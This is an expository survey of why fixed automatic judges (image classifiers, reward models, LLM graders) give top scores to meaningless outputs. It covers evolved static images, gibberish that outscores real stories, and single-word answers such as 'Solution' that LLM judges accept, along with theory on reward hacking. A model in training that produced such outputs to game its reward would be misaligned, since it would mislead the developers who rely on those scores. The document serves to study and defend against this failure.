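# Meaningless outputs that satisfy a fixed machine judge

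## What a fixed judge is, and what counts as output without meaning

An automatic judge is a program that scores or labels another program's output. Image classifiers, speech recognisers and the language models that grade a chatbot's answers during training can all serve as judges. They stand in for people, who cannot look at every output. If the judge stays fixed while a second program searches for outputs that raise its score, the search can end in outputs that score extremely well but mean nothing to people.

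The best-known case comes from *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014). Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune took a neural network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories and evolved images to raise its score for each category. Some of the images look like the static on an untuned television, but the network labelled such images as familiar objects, such as a lion or a motorcycle, with more than 99% confidence.

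A few terms describe the set-up. The judge, J, is any automatic system whose score or label decides whether an output counts as good. The generator, G, is whatever produces the outputs. For an output x the judge returns a score J(x), and the generator looks for

x* = argmax J(x),

that is, the output with the highest score. People care about something else, which one can write as V(x): whether the picture shows a lion, or whether the answer is right. V has no formula, and nobody can measure it for every output, which is why developers use J in its place. They pick J because it agrees with V on the examples they have checked. The search itself makes no use of V, so wherever J and V come apart, only J affects the result.

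Generators vary a good deal. An evolutionary search mutates outputs at random and keeps those that score best, so it needs nothing from the judge except scores. Gradient ascent works out, for every pixel, which direction of change raises the score fastest, and for that it needs the judge's internals. A language model in training is a generator too. There the developers do not look for one best output. They adjust the model's parameters θ so that the average score of its answers x to users' requests q goes up:

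maximise over θ the average of J(q, x), with x drawn from G_θ(q).

A fooling output is one that the judge accepts with a high score even though people find none of the content the score is supposed to indicate in it. That content varies from judge to judge.

### How a judge arrives at a score

To an image classifier, a picture of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 196,608 numbers. The network's layers turn that list into one raw score z for every label in its set. A last step, the softmax, converts the raw scores into probabilities:

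confidence in label i = exp(zᵢ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₖ)].

Training adjusts the network until the correct label gets a high confidence on a large collection of example photographs. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) describes the output as a conditional distribution, meaning the probability of each label given the input. Because of the division, the confidences add up to 1 for any input, including static. They also depend only on the gaps between raw scores. In a network with a thousand labels, if 999 of them have the same raw score, the remaining label needs a lead of about 12.4 to reach 99.6%. So a very high confidence means that one label is far ahead of the others, but not necessarily that the picture looks like the training photographs with that label.

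A reward model gives a single number to a text or an image. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the technique, describes the usual construction for text: developers take a language model and convert it, often with a small added layer, so that it returns one score for a whole answer. People then compare pairs of answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Training fits the scores r to these choices through the Bradley–Terry model, an old statistical model of comparisons:

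P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r_A) / [exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)].

Each recorded choice raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected answer's. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points to 95%. Adding the same constant to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged, so a score of +30 has no meaning without the scores of other answers to the same request. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, therefore warns against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of value. It recommends testing a reward model on comparisons held back from its training and on the behaviour it leads to. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, similarly treats the score from its reward model, which is built from a 72-billion-parameter language model, as a proxy for the quality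 of an answer.

An LLM judge is a large language model that developers have prompted or fine-tuned to grade answers. Many LLM judges work with a reference answer, a known good answer to the question. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, write such a judge as a function

J(q, a*, o) → {YES, NO},

where q is the question, a* the reference answer and o the response under examination. When the judge serves to train another model, YES earns a reward of 1 and NO a reward of 0. Developers turn to a language model here because fixed matching rules often fail when the same result appears in two mathematical forms, and they cannot cope with open-ended answers.

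Zhao and colleagues instructed general-purpose models to grade by comparing only the final answer with the reference answer, ignoring differences in formatting, and replying NO if the solution is unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. Under these instructions, an empty response must fail. A judge of this type can't give an unusually high score, since YES is the maximum, so researchers measure its weakness by the false positive rate, the share of worthless outputs that it accepts.

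### Fixed and retrained judges

A judge is fixed if it does not change during the generator's optimisation run. Developers may replace a reward model later, but it is still fixed for any run in which it stays the same.

*Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced a design in which the judge changes during training instead of staying fixed. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, pairs a generator, which makes images from random noise, with a judge called the discriminator, which estimates the probability that an image came from the real training data. The discriminator learns to tell the generator's current images from real ones, then the generator learns to make images that the discriminator rates as real, and the discriminator trains again on the new images.

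The mathematics of the GAN makes it clear why retraining matters. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator assigns to an image x the score

D(x) = p_data(x) / [p_data(x) + p_G(x)],

where p_data(x) is the probability density of x among real images and p_G(x) its density among the generator's images. Suppose the generator hits on a pattern of static that the current discriminator happens to rate as real. The pattern practically never occurs in real photographs, so p_data(x) is close to zero, while p_G(x) grows as the generator makes more of it. The best score for the pattern is then close to zero as well, and the next rounds of retraining push the actual score in that direction. A fixed judge has no such correction. It gives the same static the same high score however often the generator produces it.

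GANs also lack a complete guarantee, because the proof that the generator ends up reproducing the real data assumes models of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum at every step. In practice, according to the paper, a generator that trains for too long without an update to the discriminator can collapse and produce the same image from many different noise inputs.

Reward models are usually fixed. In the standard procedure described in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical study that shares the textbook's title, developers first train the reward model on human choices and then use it as a substitute objective for the model they want to improve. An early experiment in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) suggests how this can go wrong. Agents learned video games and simulated movement from a reward predictor, which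 was itself learning from comparisons that people normally supplied throughout training. When people supplied comparisons only at the beginning, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long volleys. The paper's explanation is that the situations an agent gets into change as it learns, so a predictor that stops learning captures only part of what people want. A long volley is still recognisable as Pong, so this failure is milder than a fooling output, but it arose in the same kind of set-up.

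### Altered pictures, padded answers and fooling outputs

Writers on the weaknesses of automatic judges often discuss fooling outputs together with two other phenomena. The three differ in what a person sees.

An adversarial example, in the original sense, is a recognisable input with a change too small to notice. Szegedy and colleagues started from a photograph x that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change r that made the network give x + r a wrong label of their choosing. They altered photographs of various subjects until AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled them all "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. People still see the original subject, so the picture keeps its content, and V(x) is unchanged. The evolved static has no original photograph, because the search begins from random pixels.

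Padded or flattering answers are a different matter. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, review earlier work which found that reward models give higher scores to overlong answers and to answers that agree with the user or sound persuasive. Such answers are readable, and even a careful reader may, like the judge, overrate how thorough and helpful they are. Their worth is a matter of degree, and reasonable readers can differ over it.

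A fooling output has no content for readers to disagree about. Zhang and colleagues asked a generator they had trained against a reward model for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. It returned repeated programming names such as "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages. The reward model gave this output +43.75, compared with +30.63 for the story that GPT-5, a commercial language model, wrote for the same request. A fooling output must score high as well as lack content, so strings of random tokens (the word fragments that language models process) did not qualify. They were just as unreadable, but the same reward model scored them far below real answers.

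Some outputs are borderline. Zhao and colleagues found that a number of LLM judges accept the single word "Solution" as a correct response to a question. The judge's YES is supposed to mean that the response agrees with the reference answer. "Solution" is an ordinary English word, but it contains no answer to compare with the reference, so it is a fooling output by the definition above. So are a lone colon and a response that ends after announcing a step-by-step solution. A wrong number, however, is an answer that a reader can check and reject, so a judge that accepts it has made an ordinary grading mistake.

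An output lacks meaning only relative to a request. If someone asks for the English translation of the German word *Lösung*, "Solution" is a good reply.

### A working test

Whether an output means anything depends on how people understand it, so the test has to involve them. A picture counts as meaningless if people who see it without the judge's label cannot say what it is supposed to be. A response to a request counts as meaningless if people who read the two together can see that it makes no attempt to answer.

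Viewers must not know the label, because the label changes what they see. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image evolved for "starfish" contains the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and one evolved for "baseball" has red stitching on a white background. Someone who knows the label can find these features and begin to understand the classifier's output but, they write, would not name the class without being told the label. Researchers have since disputed how much people can recognize in such images when they choose from a list of candidate labels.

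It would also be unfair to demand the exact label. ImageNet, the photograph collection used to train these classifiers, has separate categories for Japanese spaniels and Blenheim spaniels, and many people could name neither breed from a clear photograph. They would still say that it shows a small dog, which is all the test requires.

Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues reported a trial with observers; both relied on readers to look at the examples and agree. That seems safe enough for plain static and strings of programming names, but for the more patterned images it is an assumption that needs an experiment.

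Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, use the term "rubbish class" for degenerate inputs that a person would place in none of a classifier's categories. They credit Nguyen and colleagues with making this older idea popular again under the name "fooling images". An input can be rubbish whatever score the classifier gives it, but a fooling image must also receive a confident label. The traditional remedy was to give the classifier an extra output for rubbish. Without one, Goodfellow and colleagues would want the classifier to spread its confidence almost evenly over its labels when the input is rubbish. With a thousand labels, that is about 0.1% each, whereas the evolved static received more than 99% for one label.

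## Theory: why meaningless inputs can receive high scores

Even a judge simple enough to work out by hand can give its highest score to an image unlike any real example. Suppose it looks at images of n pixels, each either +1 or −1. Every pixel xᵢ has a weight wᵢ, which is +1/√n or −1/√n, and the judge adds up

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

The logistic function, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), turns this sum into a confidence between 0 and 1. A pixel with the same sign as its weight raises the sum by 1/√n, and a pixel with the opposite sign lowers it by the same amount.

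Suppose a typical natural image of the class has a sum of 3, which gives a confidence of 95%. In a 100-pixel image, 65 pixels then match the signs of their weights and 35 do not. Each pixel of a random image matches half the time, so the sum averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and only about one random image in 570 reaches 3. But an image that copies the sign of every weight has a sum of √n. For 100 pixels, the sum is 10 and the confidence is 99.995%. For 10,000 pixels, the sum is 100 and the confidence is less than 10⁻⁴³ below 1.

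Random sampling will not find the copied image, because only one of the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible 100-pixel images matches every sign. The best of a million random images usually scores a little under 5. But a search that flips one random pixel at a time, and keeps the flips that raise the score, finds the copied image after about 450 tries. With 10,000 pixels, the search passes the natural score of 3 after roughly 300 tries and reaches the maximum of 100 after about 91,000. So a judge can give low scores to nearly all random inputs, as the reward model did with random tokens, even though a simple search quickly finds meaningless inputs that score high.

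The example also shows that the gap between the best image and a natural one grows with dimension. The gap is 7 points at 100 pixels and 97 points at 10,000 if natural images still score 3. If 65% of the pixels still match in the larger image, natural images score 30 and the gap is 70.

The copied image is meaningless only if the pattern formed by the weights is meaningless. If the weights happened to draw a lion, the image would show a lion. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic judge of this form to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it was right 98.4% of the time. The signs of its weights form a pattern that people cannot readily connect with the difference between a 3 and a 7. When the researchers shifted every pixel by a quarter of its range according to that pattern, the judge misclassified 99% of the digits.

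*Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet*, a 2015 blog post by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, repeats the exercise with photographs. Karpathy trained a linear judge on 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet pictures. When he added some of the weights for "goldfish" or another label to random noise, the judge gave the noise that label. The judge was right only 3% of the time on a thousand categories, so the result shows that fooling does not require a deep network but reveals little about how good judges behave. Karpathy also found that judges with smooth weights were harder to fool than those with noisy weights but less accurate (1.6%), so training for accuracy did not favour weights that look like objects.

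### Local linearity in high dimension

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable to many small input changes for the same reason linear judges are. If someone changes each of a linear judge's n inputs by ε in the direction that raises the score, and the weights have an average size of m, the raw score rises by εmn. The total effect therefore grows with the number of pixels in an image, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. In Karpathy's example, ten inputs have a weighted sum of −3, which gives a confidence of 5%. Shifting each input by 0.5 in the helpful direction adds 5 to the sum and raises the confidence to 88%.

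A deep network consists largely of linear or nearly linear parts, because these are easy to train, although the network as a whole is not linear. Goodfellow and colleagues moved a picture of a handwritten 4 along a single direction and plotted the network's raw scores for all ten digits. The plots consisted of straight pieces. The network gave wrong labels over long stretches, and its predictions became extreme once the picture had become meaningless.

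A further test included a judge without this linearity, a radial basis function (RBF) network. It scores an input by its distance from stored points, so its response fades as the input moves away from them. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to several judges of handwritten digits. A deep network gave more than 50% confidence to some digit for 98% of the noise images, a linear judge did so for 60%, and an RBF network for none. These results fit the explanation, but the noise was unusually strong. Its values had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, whereas the digits' pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so most of the noise inputs were not valid pictures.

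The linear explanation applies only partly to deep networks. In a linear judge, the best direction for raising the score is the same for every input and can be read from the weights. In a deep network, that direction changes as the input moves, so a large gain from one small step does not guarantee equal gains from the next thousand. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that deep networks, unlike linear ones, can represent functions that resist such changes, but ordinary training does not require them to learn such functions. Linearity is therefore a reason to expect the weakness in networks trained in the usual way, but it does not prove that every network must have it.

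### Labels for regions without data

Nguyen and colleagues put forward a different leading hypothesis for their evolved images. An ordinary classifier is a discriminative model: it learns only p(y|x), the conditional distribution over labels, and not p(x), the probability of meeting the input x in the first place. By Bayes' rule,

p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / p(x),

and the division removes all information about how rare x is. Suppose lions make up half of all photographs, and a certain pattern of static would occur once in 10⁵⁰ photographs of lions and once in 10⁶⁰ photographs of anything else. Then p(lion|x) is 1 − 10⁻¹⁰, although nobody will ever take such a photograph. A classifier that estimated p(y|x) without any error would be practically certain of the lion.

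Training does not correct a network's errors on inputs far from its training data. The small judge assigns almost half of the 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible 100-pixel images to the class, while a training set might hold a million. Nguyen and colleagues describe the same situation in ImageNet networks, where the region that belongs to a label can be much larger than the area its training photographs occupy, and an image far from the region's boundaries gets high confidence. Karpathy notes that the usual training objective does not enforce an even spread of confidence far from the training data.

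Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model, which learns p(x) along with the labels, could lower its confidence when p(x) is low. They could not test the idea because the generative models of 2014 did not scale to images as large as ImageNet's.

The worked example suggests that an image can be unlike the data without being improbable. Suppose that each pixel of a natural image matches its weight with a probability of 65%, independently of the others. The single most probable image is then the copied one, at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, while a particular image with 65 matches has a probability of only about 8 × 10⁻²⁹. Natural images still have around 65 matches, because there are some 10²⁷ ways to choose which pixels match. So p(x) alone would not reveal the copied image, but its sum would, because it is about seven standard deviations above the average for the class. This calculation is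 only a warning, since real pixels depend on one another.

Reward models have even larger empty regions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of a hundred tokens, and people compare a tiny, mostly sensible selection of them. The statistical study *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that a reward model must be reliable in the parts of the output space that optimisation will reach, as well as fit the recorded preferences.

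### Scaling an input up

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass positive numbers on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region l its raw scores are exactly a linear function plus a constant, f(x) = Vˡx + aˡ. They proved that, for almost every input x, multiplying x by a number α makes the network's confidence in some label k tend to 1 as α tends to infinity.

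In the proof, αx moves away from the origin along a straight line as α increases. The line crosses only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance αx stays in one of them. There each raw score grows linearly with α, at its own rate, and the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others keeps widening. Since the softmax depends only on the gaps between raw scores, the confidence in that label approaches 1. In the small judge, a random image with a sum of 1 gets 73% confidence. Multiplying its pixels by 10 raises the sum to 10 and the confidence to 99.995%.

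The theorem requires a network that is piecewise linear in this sense, which covers the common convolutional and residual designs with ReLUs. It also requires that no two labels have identical rows in Vˡ, since their scores would grow at the same rate. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very mild for a normally trained network. "Almost every" excludes the rare inputs for which two labels tie. Classifiers are commonly made less confident by dividing all raw scores by a constant, but this does not prevent the outcome, because a larger α offsets the division.

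The theorem also assumes that inputs can be scaled up without limit. Real pixels have a minimum and a maximum, so it does not apply directly to pictures. Hein and colleagues therefore tested what happens within the permitted range. They multiplied random noise until a network's confidence reached 99.9%, which took a median factor of 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on photographed house numbers. Then they brought the rescaled images back within the valid range. On each of four networks, at least 98.7% of the resulting images still received more than 95% confidence. The theorem does not guarantee this result for valid pictures, and a different network could behave differently.

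The researchers also tested smoothed random noise, which received an average top confidence of 46% from the digit network and between 61% and 83% from the other three. When they used gradient ascent to change each pixel by up to 0.3 of its range, the average rose to a rounded 100% for all four networks.

RBF networks behave in the opposite way. Hein and colleagues proved that, far enough from all training examples, an RBF network's confidence in each of K labels comes arbitrarily close to 1/K. High confidence far from the training data is thus a property of particular designs. However, Goodfellow and colleagues found that RBF networks generalise poorly, because their units respond only near their stored points. They also could not train deeper versions that both fit the data well and resisted adversarial perturbations.

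### Predictive features that people do not use

The explanations so far treat the judge's score on a fooling output as a mistake made far from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the judge may instead be responding to something real. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful if

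average of y · f(x) ≥ ρ, with ρ > 0.

It is γ-robustly useful if the average stays at or above γ even after an opponent has made the worst permitted change δ to each input:

average of min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ≥ γ, with γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Single pixels in the worked example are features of this kind. If a pixel matches its weight in 65% of images of the class and in 35% of other images, its value is 0.3-useful. An opponent who may flip the pixel can turn the average into −1. On this view, the copied image combines a hundred weak but valid clues that all indicate the same class, which never happens in natural images.

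The main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Ilyas and colleagues took each training picture, chose a target category, altered the picture imperceptibly until a standard network gave it the target label, and then stored it under that label. To a person, the new collection looks mislabelled, with a dog labelled as a cat, for example. When the targets were random, a new network trained only on this collection still classified 63.3% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The alterations must therefore have carried information about real pictures in the target categories.

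One objection is that traces of the visible content could have leaked into the random targets, and Gabriel Goh later found that this leakage does allow a small amount of accuracy. The researchers also ran a second version in which they chose targets by a fixed rule, for instance labeling every dog image "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would then mislabel real dogs as cats, so any leakage should lower its score. The new network still reached 43.7% accuracy, and 64.4% on a reduced version of ImageNet.

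The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) concludes that such features are useful for prediction even though people cannot recognise them. It suggests that human eyesight may be too coarse, or that people cannot take in fine patterns spread over a whole image. If so, the static that a classifier labels a lion could contain statistical patterns that are typical of lion photographs but invisible to people.

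That last step goes beyond the evidence, since Ilyas and colleagues worked with slightly altered photographs, not static. They also accept that non-robust features are not the only cause. Preetum Nakkiran constructed altered pictures that fool a network without using such features, and other networks can learn nothing from those pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes a rival cause, superposition, in which a network layer stores more features than it has neurons.

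### Where the explanations disagree

Several of these explanations can be true of the same network, but they lead to different expectations about whether independently trained judges will agree. If a fooling output depends on how one network happens to extend its labels into regions without training data, there is no particular reason to expect a second network to give it the same label. The scaling theorem doesn't provide a reason either, because it guarantees only that every ReLU network becomes confident in some label, which may differ between networks.

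Goodfellow and colleagues expected agreement because, they proposed, networks trained on the same task all come to resemble the linear judge that the data would produce, and therefore share its weak directions. Ilyas and colleagues expected it because networks that learn from the same kind of data pick up the same features. To test this, they trained five network designs on the "mislabelled" pictures made with one network, a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's altered pictures most often fooled the designs that had learned most from this collection, which is consistent with their explanation. The results for evolved images are mixed. Nguyen and colleagues found some that fooled a second network and others that fooled only the network they had evolved against. Shared features or shared weights can explain the images that fooled both networks, while the others seem to depend on quirks of a single network.

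Researchers also disagree about whether the remedy is to change the training data or the architecture. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training pictures so that they mainly kept features used by a network already trained to resist alterations. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a network that also had good accuracy on altered pictures. If linear parts were the whole cause, changing the pictures should have made little difference, so the data matter as well as the architecture. Switching to RBF networks, however, removed the false confidence on noise without any change in the data.

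### Optimisation against imperfect reward models

Theoretical work from 2025 and 2026 mostly studies what happens when a generator optimises a score J that is close to true quality V on ordinary outputs, without analysing the judge's internals. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The score is 60% true acceptability and 40% a spurious component, which is very high for output C.

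| Output | Share of ordinary outputs | True acceptability | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The judge looks sound on ordinary outputs because it prefers A to B and C rarely occurs. A generator that maximises the score will produce only C. Milder optimisation helps at first. Random outputs have an average acceptability of 0.74. If the generator draws four outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the average rises to 0.84. If it draws a hundred, C is nearly always among them, and the average drops to 0.47.

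*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a certain class of optimisation methods, average true quality changes direction at most once as optimisation gets stronger, provided that true quality is bounded and some regularity conditions hold. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it also allows quality to keep rising however strong the optimisation gets.

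Whether optimising for the judge's score improves quality depends on how large the judge's errors can get. The score is J = V + E, where V is the output's quality and E is the judge's error, so an output can reach an extreme score through extreme quality or extreme error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results for particular families of probability distributions. In these results, optimisation remains useful if extreme quality is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become relatively more common, optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful.

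*Chasing the Tail* (2025) likewise concludes that errors among high rewards do far more damage than errors among low ones. In one of its cases, a judge ranks the worst outputs in reverse order but keeps them all below the good ones, which does little harm to a generator looking for the best output. A fooling output is a worse error because the judge gives a top score to something that belongs at the bottom of the scale.

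*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) analyzes the method of drawing N answers and keeping the one with the highest score. It proves a result for a simplified linear setting in which the learned reward is close to the true one on typical answers. Choosing by raw score does worse there than a rule that marks down unfamiliar answers, and the gap grows at least in proportion to √log N. The highest sum among N random images in the worked example grows at the same slow rate. Finding one with a sum of 10 would take about 10²³ random images of 10,000 pixels. Gradient ascent and training find high scores far more efficiently than random sampling, so a judge that works for choosing among a hundred answers may still fail in training.

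Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, include the amount of human feedback. In their model the true gain from optimisation obeys

gain ≤ σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among possible answers, M is the number of comparisons used to build the judge, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given request. K is the most the generator may move from its starting model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the quantity on which a KL penalty is based. If σ is 1 and pM is 10,000, the true gain cannot exceed about 4.5, however hard the generator optimises. With a hundred times as many comparisons, that limit rises only to 5.4. A generator that moves further than the data can support will keep raising its score but cannot gain more quality.

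This explains why real improvement stops, but not why outputs become meaningless. Aouad and colleagues assume that the quality of different answers varies independently along a bell curve, so an answer that appeared in none of the comparisons has average expected quality. A more realistic model would have to include the fact that most possible texts are gibberish, which is much worse than average.

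*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reaches the harsher conclusion that a sufficiently capable agent maximising a score will bring about a catastrophe unless the score carries an astronomical number of bits of information about true reward. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so human feedback provides information slowly by that standard. But the paper also proves that even a few bits can help. Under its conditions, there is always an imperfect score that improves on the present state of affairs, provided the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

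### What remains open about a given judge

Optimising against an imperfect judge does harm only if the judge's errors change the order of outputs near the top of its ranking and the generator can produce the misranked outputs. If the judge's score J(x) is always the true value V(x) plus 5, every score is wrong, but the highest-scoring output is still the best one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that reducing a rich goal to a single number does not prove that exploitation must occur, since a single number can still rank outputs correctly. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) is therefore too sweeping when it describes harm from aggressive optimisation against an imperfect score as inevitable.

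It is hard to tell from theory whether a given judge has such errors, because the results above depend on how V and J behave together on extreme outputs, and nobody has measured V for those outputs. A developer would have to find the judge's extreme errors before knowing how common they are.

The theory of image classifiers also applies only partly to text. The theorem of Hein and colleagues does not cover language models, because a sentence cannot be multiplied by 10 and because attention and normalisation layers are not piecewise linear. Many small effects may add up to a high score when a trained generator produces long strings of gibberish. They can hardly explain why an LLM judge accepts the single word "Solution", which is too short for many effects to add up and which people can find without any optimisation. A more plausible cause in that case is a lack of similar examples in the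 judge's training, which researchers can test by adding such examples and retraining the judge.

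## Controlled experiments on image classifiers

Image classifiers are convenient fixed judges because a researcher can download a trained network, leave its weights unchanged, search for images that raise its confidence, and inspect the results. A single meaningless image with a high score proves that such images exist and that this kind of search can find them. These experiments cannot show how often such images occur without a deliberate search, because the researcher chooses the judge and the method and keeps searching until the score stops rising.

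Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiments on which most later work builds. They write that they had hoped to produce recognisable images rather than meaningless ones. Their judges were AlexNet, trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and LeNet, a smaller network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. AlexNet's top label was wrong for 42.6% of test photographs, near the best performance of the time. LeNet misclassified 0.94% of test digits.

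### Three kinds of search

The main method was an evolutionary search that keeps one champion for each label, the image that has received the highest confidence for that label so far. At each step, the program mutates a randomly chosen champion and runs the result through the network. The new image replaces the champion for every label on which it scores higher. A mutated copy of the champion for one species of lizard can therefore become the champion for another.

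The way a program stores an image affects which images it can easily produce, so Nguyen and colleagues tried two encodings. One stores every pixel value as an independent number and starts from random static. At first each number has a 10% chance of mutating, and this rate halves every thousand generations. The evolved images still look like static.

The other encoding stores a small network called a compositional pattern-producing network, or CPPN. It takes a pixel's position (x, y) and returns its colour. Evolution alters the network instead of the pixels, so one mutation can change the whole picture. The CPPN's units apply simple functions such as sine waves and bell curves. Passing x through a bell curve makes the left and right halves mirror each other, and passing y through a sine wave repeats a pattern from top to bottom. The resulting images have stripes, grids and symmetrical shapes.

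The third method was gradient ascent on the pixels. It started from the average ImageNet picture plus a little noise and continued until the classifier's confidence in a chosen label reached 99.99%.

### Results for digits and photographs

With independent pixels, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce unrecognisable images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. By 200 generations, the median confidence was 99.99% with either encoding. The patterned images that LeNet labelled as 1 tended to contain vertical bars, and those it labelled as 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

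Nguyen and colleagues suspected that LeNet was easy to fool because it had learned from only 60,000 digits. AlexNet, which had a much larger training set, was indeed harder to fool with independent pixels. After 20,000 generations, the median confidence across the thousand labels was only 21.59%, although the images for 45 labels reached 99%. With the patterned encoding, the median rose to 88.11% after 5,000 generations.

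The low figure for independent pixels is partly due to the search method. The mutation rate keeps halving, so by generation 15,000 the average mutation changes less than one of a picture's 196,608 numbers, and the last quarter of the run could achieve very little.

*Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports AlexNet's confidence on real photographs, which can be compared with the 88% figure. The median was 60.3% over all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and 86.7% over those AlexNet labelled correctly. A confidence threshold high enough to reject half of the correctly labelled photographs would therefore still accept about half of the patterned champions.

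Gradient ascent also reached 99.99% confidence with mostly unrecognisable images. When the researchers added a term that kept pixel values close to the average picture, recognisable features began to appear and the average confidence fell to 98.6%. Blurring the image at each step as well made some pictures clearer still, but with the strongest blurring, confidence for many labels never reached 99%. Recognisable images could therefore score almost as high as unrecognisable ones, but nothing in an unrestricted search steered it towards them.

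### The drawing method and the repeated parts

CPPNs can produce images that both people and AlexNet recognise when people do the selecting. Nguyen and colleagues showed this with pictures from PicBreeder, a website where visitors breed CPPN images by choosing the ones they like as parents for the next generation. The visitors had named their pictures, and AlexNet's top label was often related to the name. The comparison with the automatic search is not exact, because PicBreeder users followed their own tastes and named the results themselves, whereas the search had to produce images for a thousand preset labels.

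Many of the patterned images repeat one element. This could be a side effect of the encoding, which tends to produce repetition, or the repetition could be raising the score. The researchers removed some of the copies by hand and tested the images on AlexNet again. In many cases its confidence fell slightly, so the extra copies had raised the score, but only by a little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that AlexNet relies more on small and medium-sized features than on the overall structure of an object. They argue that a network that had learned the structure of a remote control should be less confident when the buttons repeat endlessly.

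The champions varied widely between labels, which is further evidence that the search was picking up features connected with the labels. Within a run, related labels often had similar champions. One type of image scored highly for three kinds of lizard, and another for three kinds of small, fluffy dog. A fresh run found different types of image for the same animals, so there were many separate ways to fool the same network about a single label.

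### Transfer to other networks

The *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* reports two tests of whether patterned images evolved against one network also fool another. In one, the two networks had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. On average, 64.4% of the images evolved against an ImageNet-trained network kept their top label on the second network. If the labels had been unrelated, about 0.1% would have matched.

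High confidence carried over much less often. Both twins gave the same label with at least 99% confidence to only 6.1% of the images. Among the images that kept their label, 96.6% scored higher on the network they had evolved against. For the digit networks, 46.0% of the images kept their label, and 27.3% kept it with at least 99% confidence from both networks.

The other test used two networks of different designs, AlexNet and GoogLeNet, trained on the same photographs. AlexNet gave the same top label as GoogLeNet to 20.7% of the images evolved against GoogLeNet, and GoogLeNet matched AlexNet's top label on 17.3% of the images evolved against AlexNet. Both rates are far above chance, but a second judge of a different design would still have given a different top label to about four images out of five.

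### Random noise and the choice of a label

Goodfellow and colleagues doubted that it took thousands of generations of evolution to produce meaningless images that fool a classifier. A deep digit-recognition network failed their noise test on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8% in its mistakes. A similar network trained on CIFAR-10's small colour photographs assigned a label with more than 50% confidence to 93.4% of a thousand noise images, with an average confidence of 84.4%.

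The softmax explains part of this, since its confidences must add up to 1. The researchers replaced it with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit, which meant all ten outputs could be no. The digit network's error rate fell to 68%, but its average confidence on the mistakes was still 87.9%.

These percentages measure how often the judge fails on noise, not how often a generator in training would arrive at such inputs.

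The test was also lenient because a false positive counted whichever label the network gave it. A search for one chosen label has to discard all the other mistakes, and the mistakes were very unevenly distributed across labels. The 10,000 noise images produced thousands of false 5s, which made up 45.3% of the digit network's false positives, but no false 8s. The colour network labelled about half of its false positives as frogs and none as aeroplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks.

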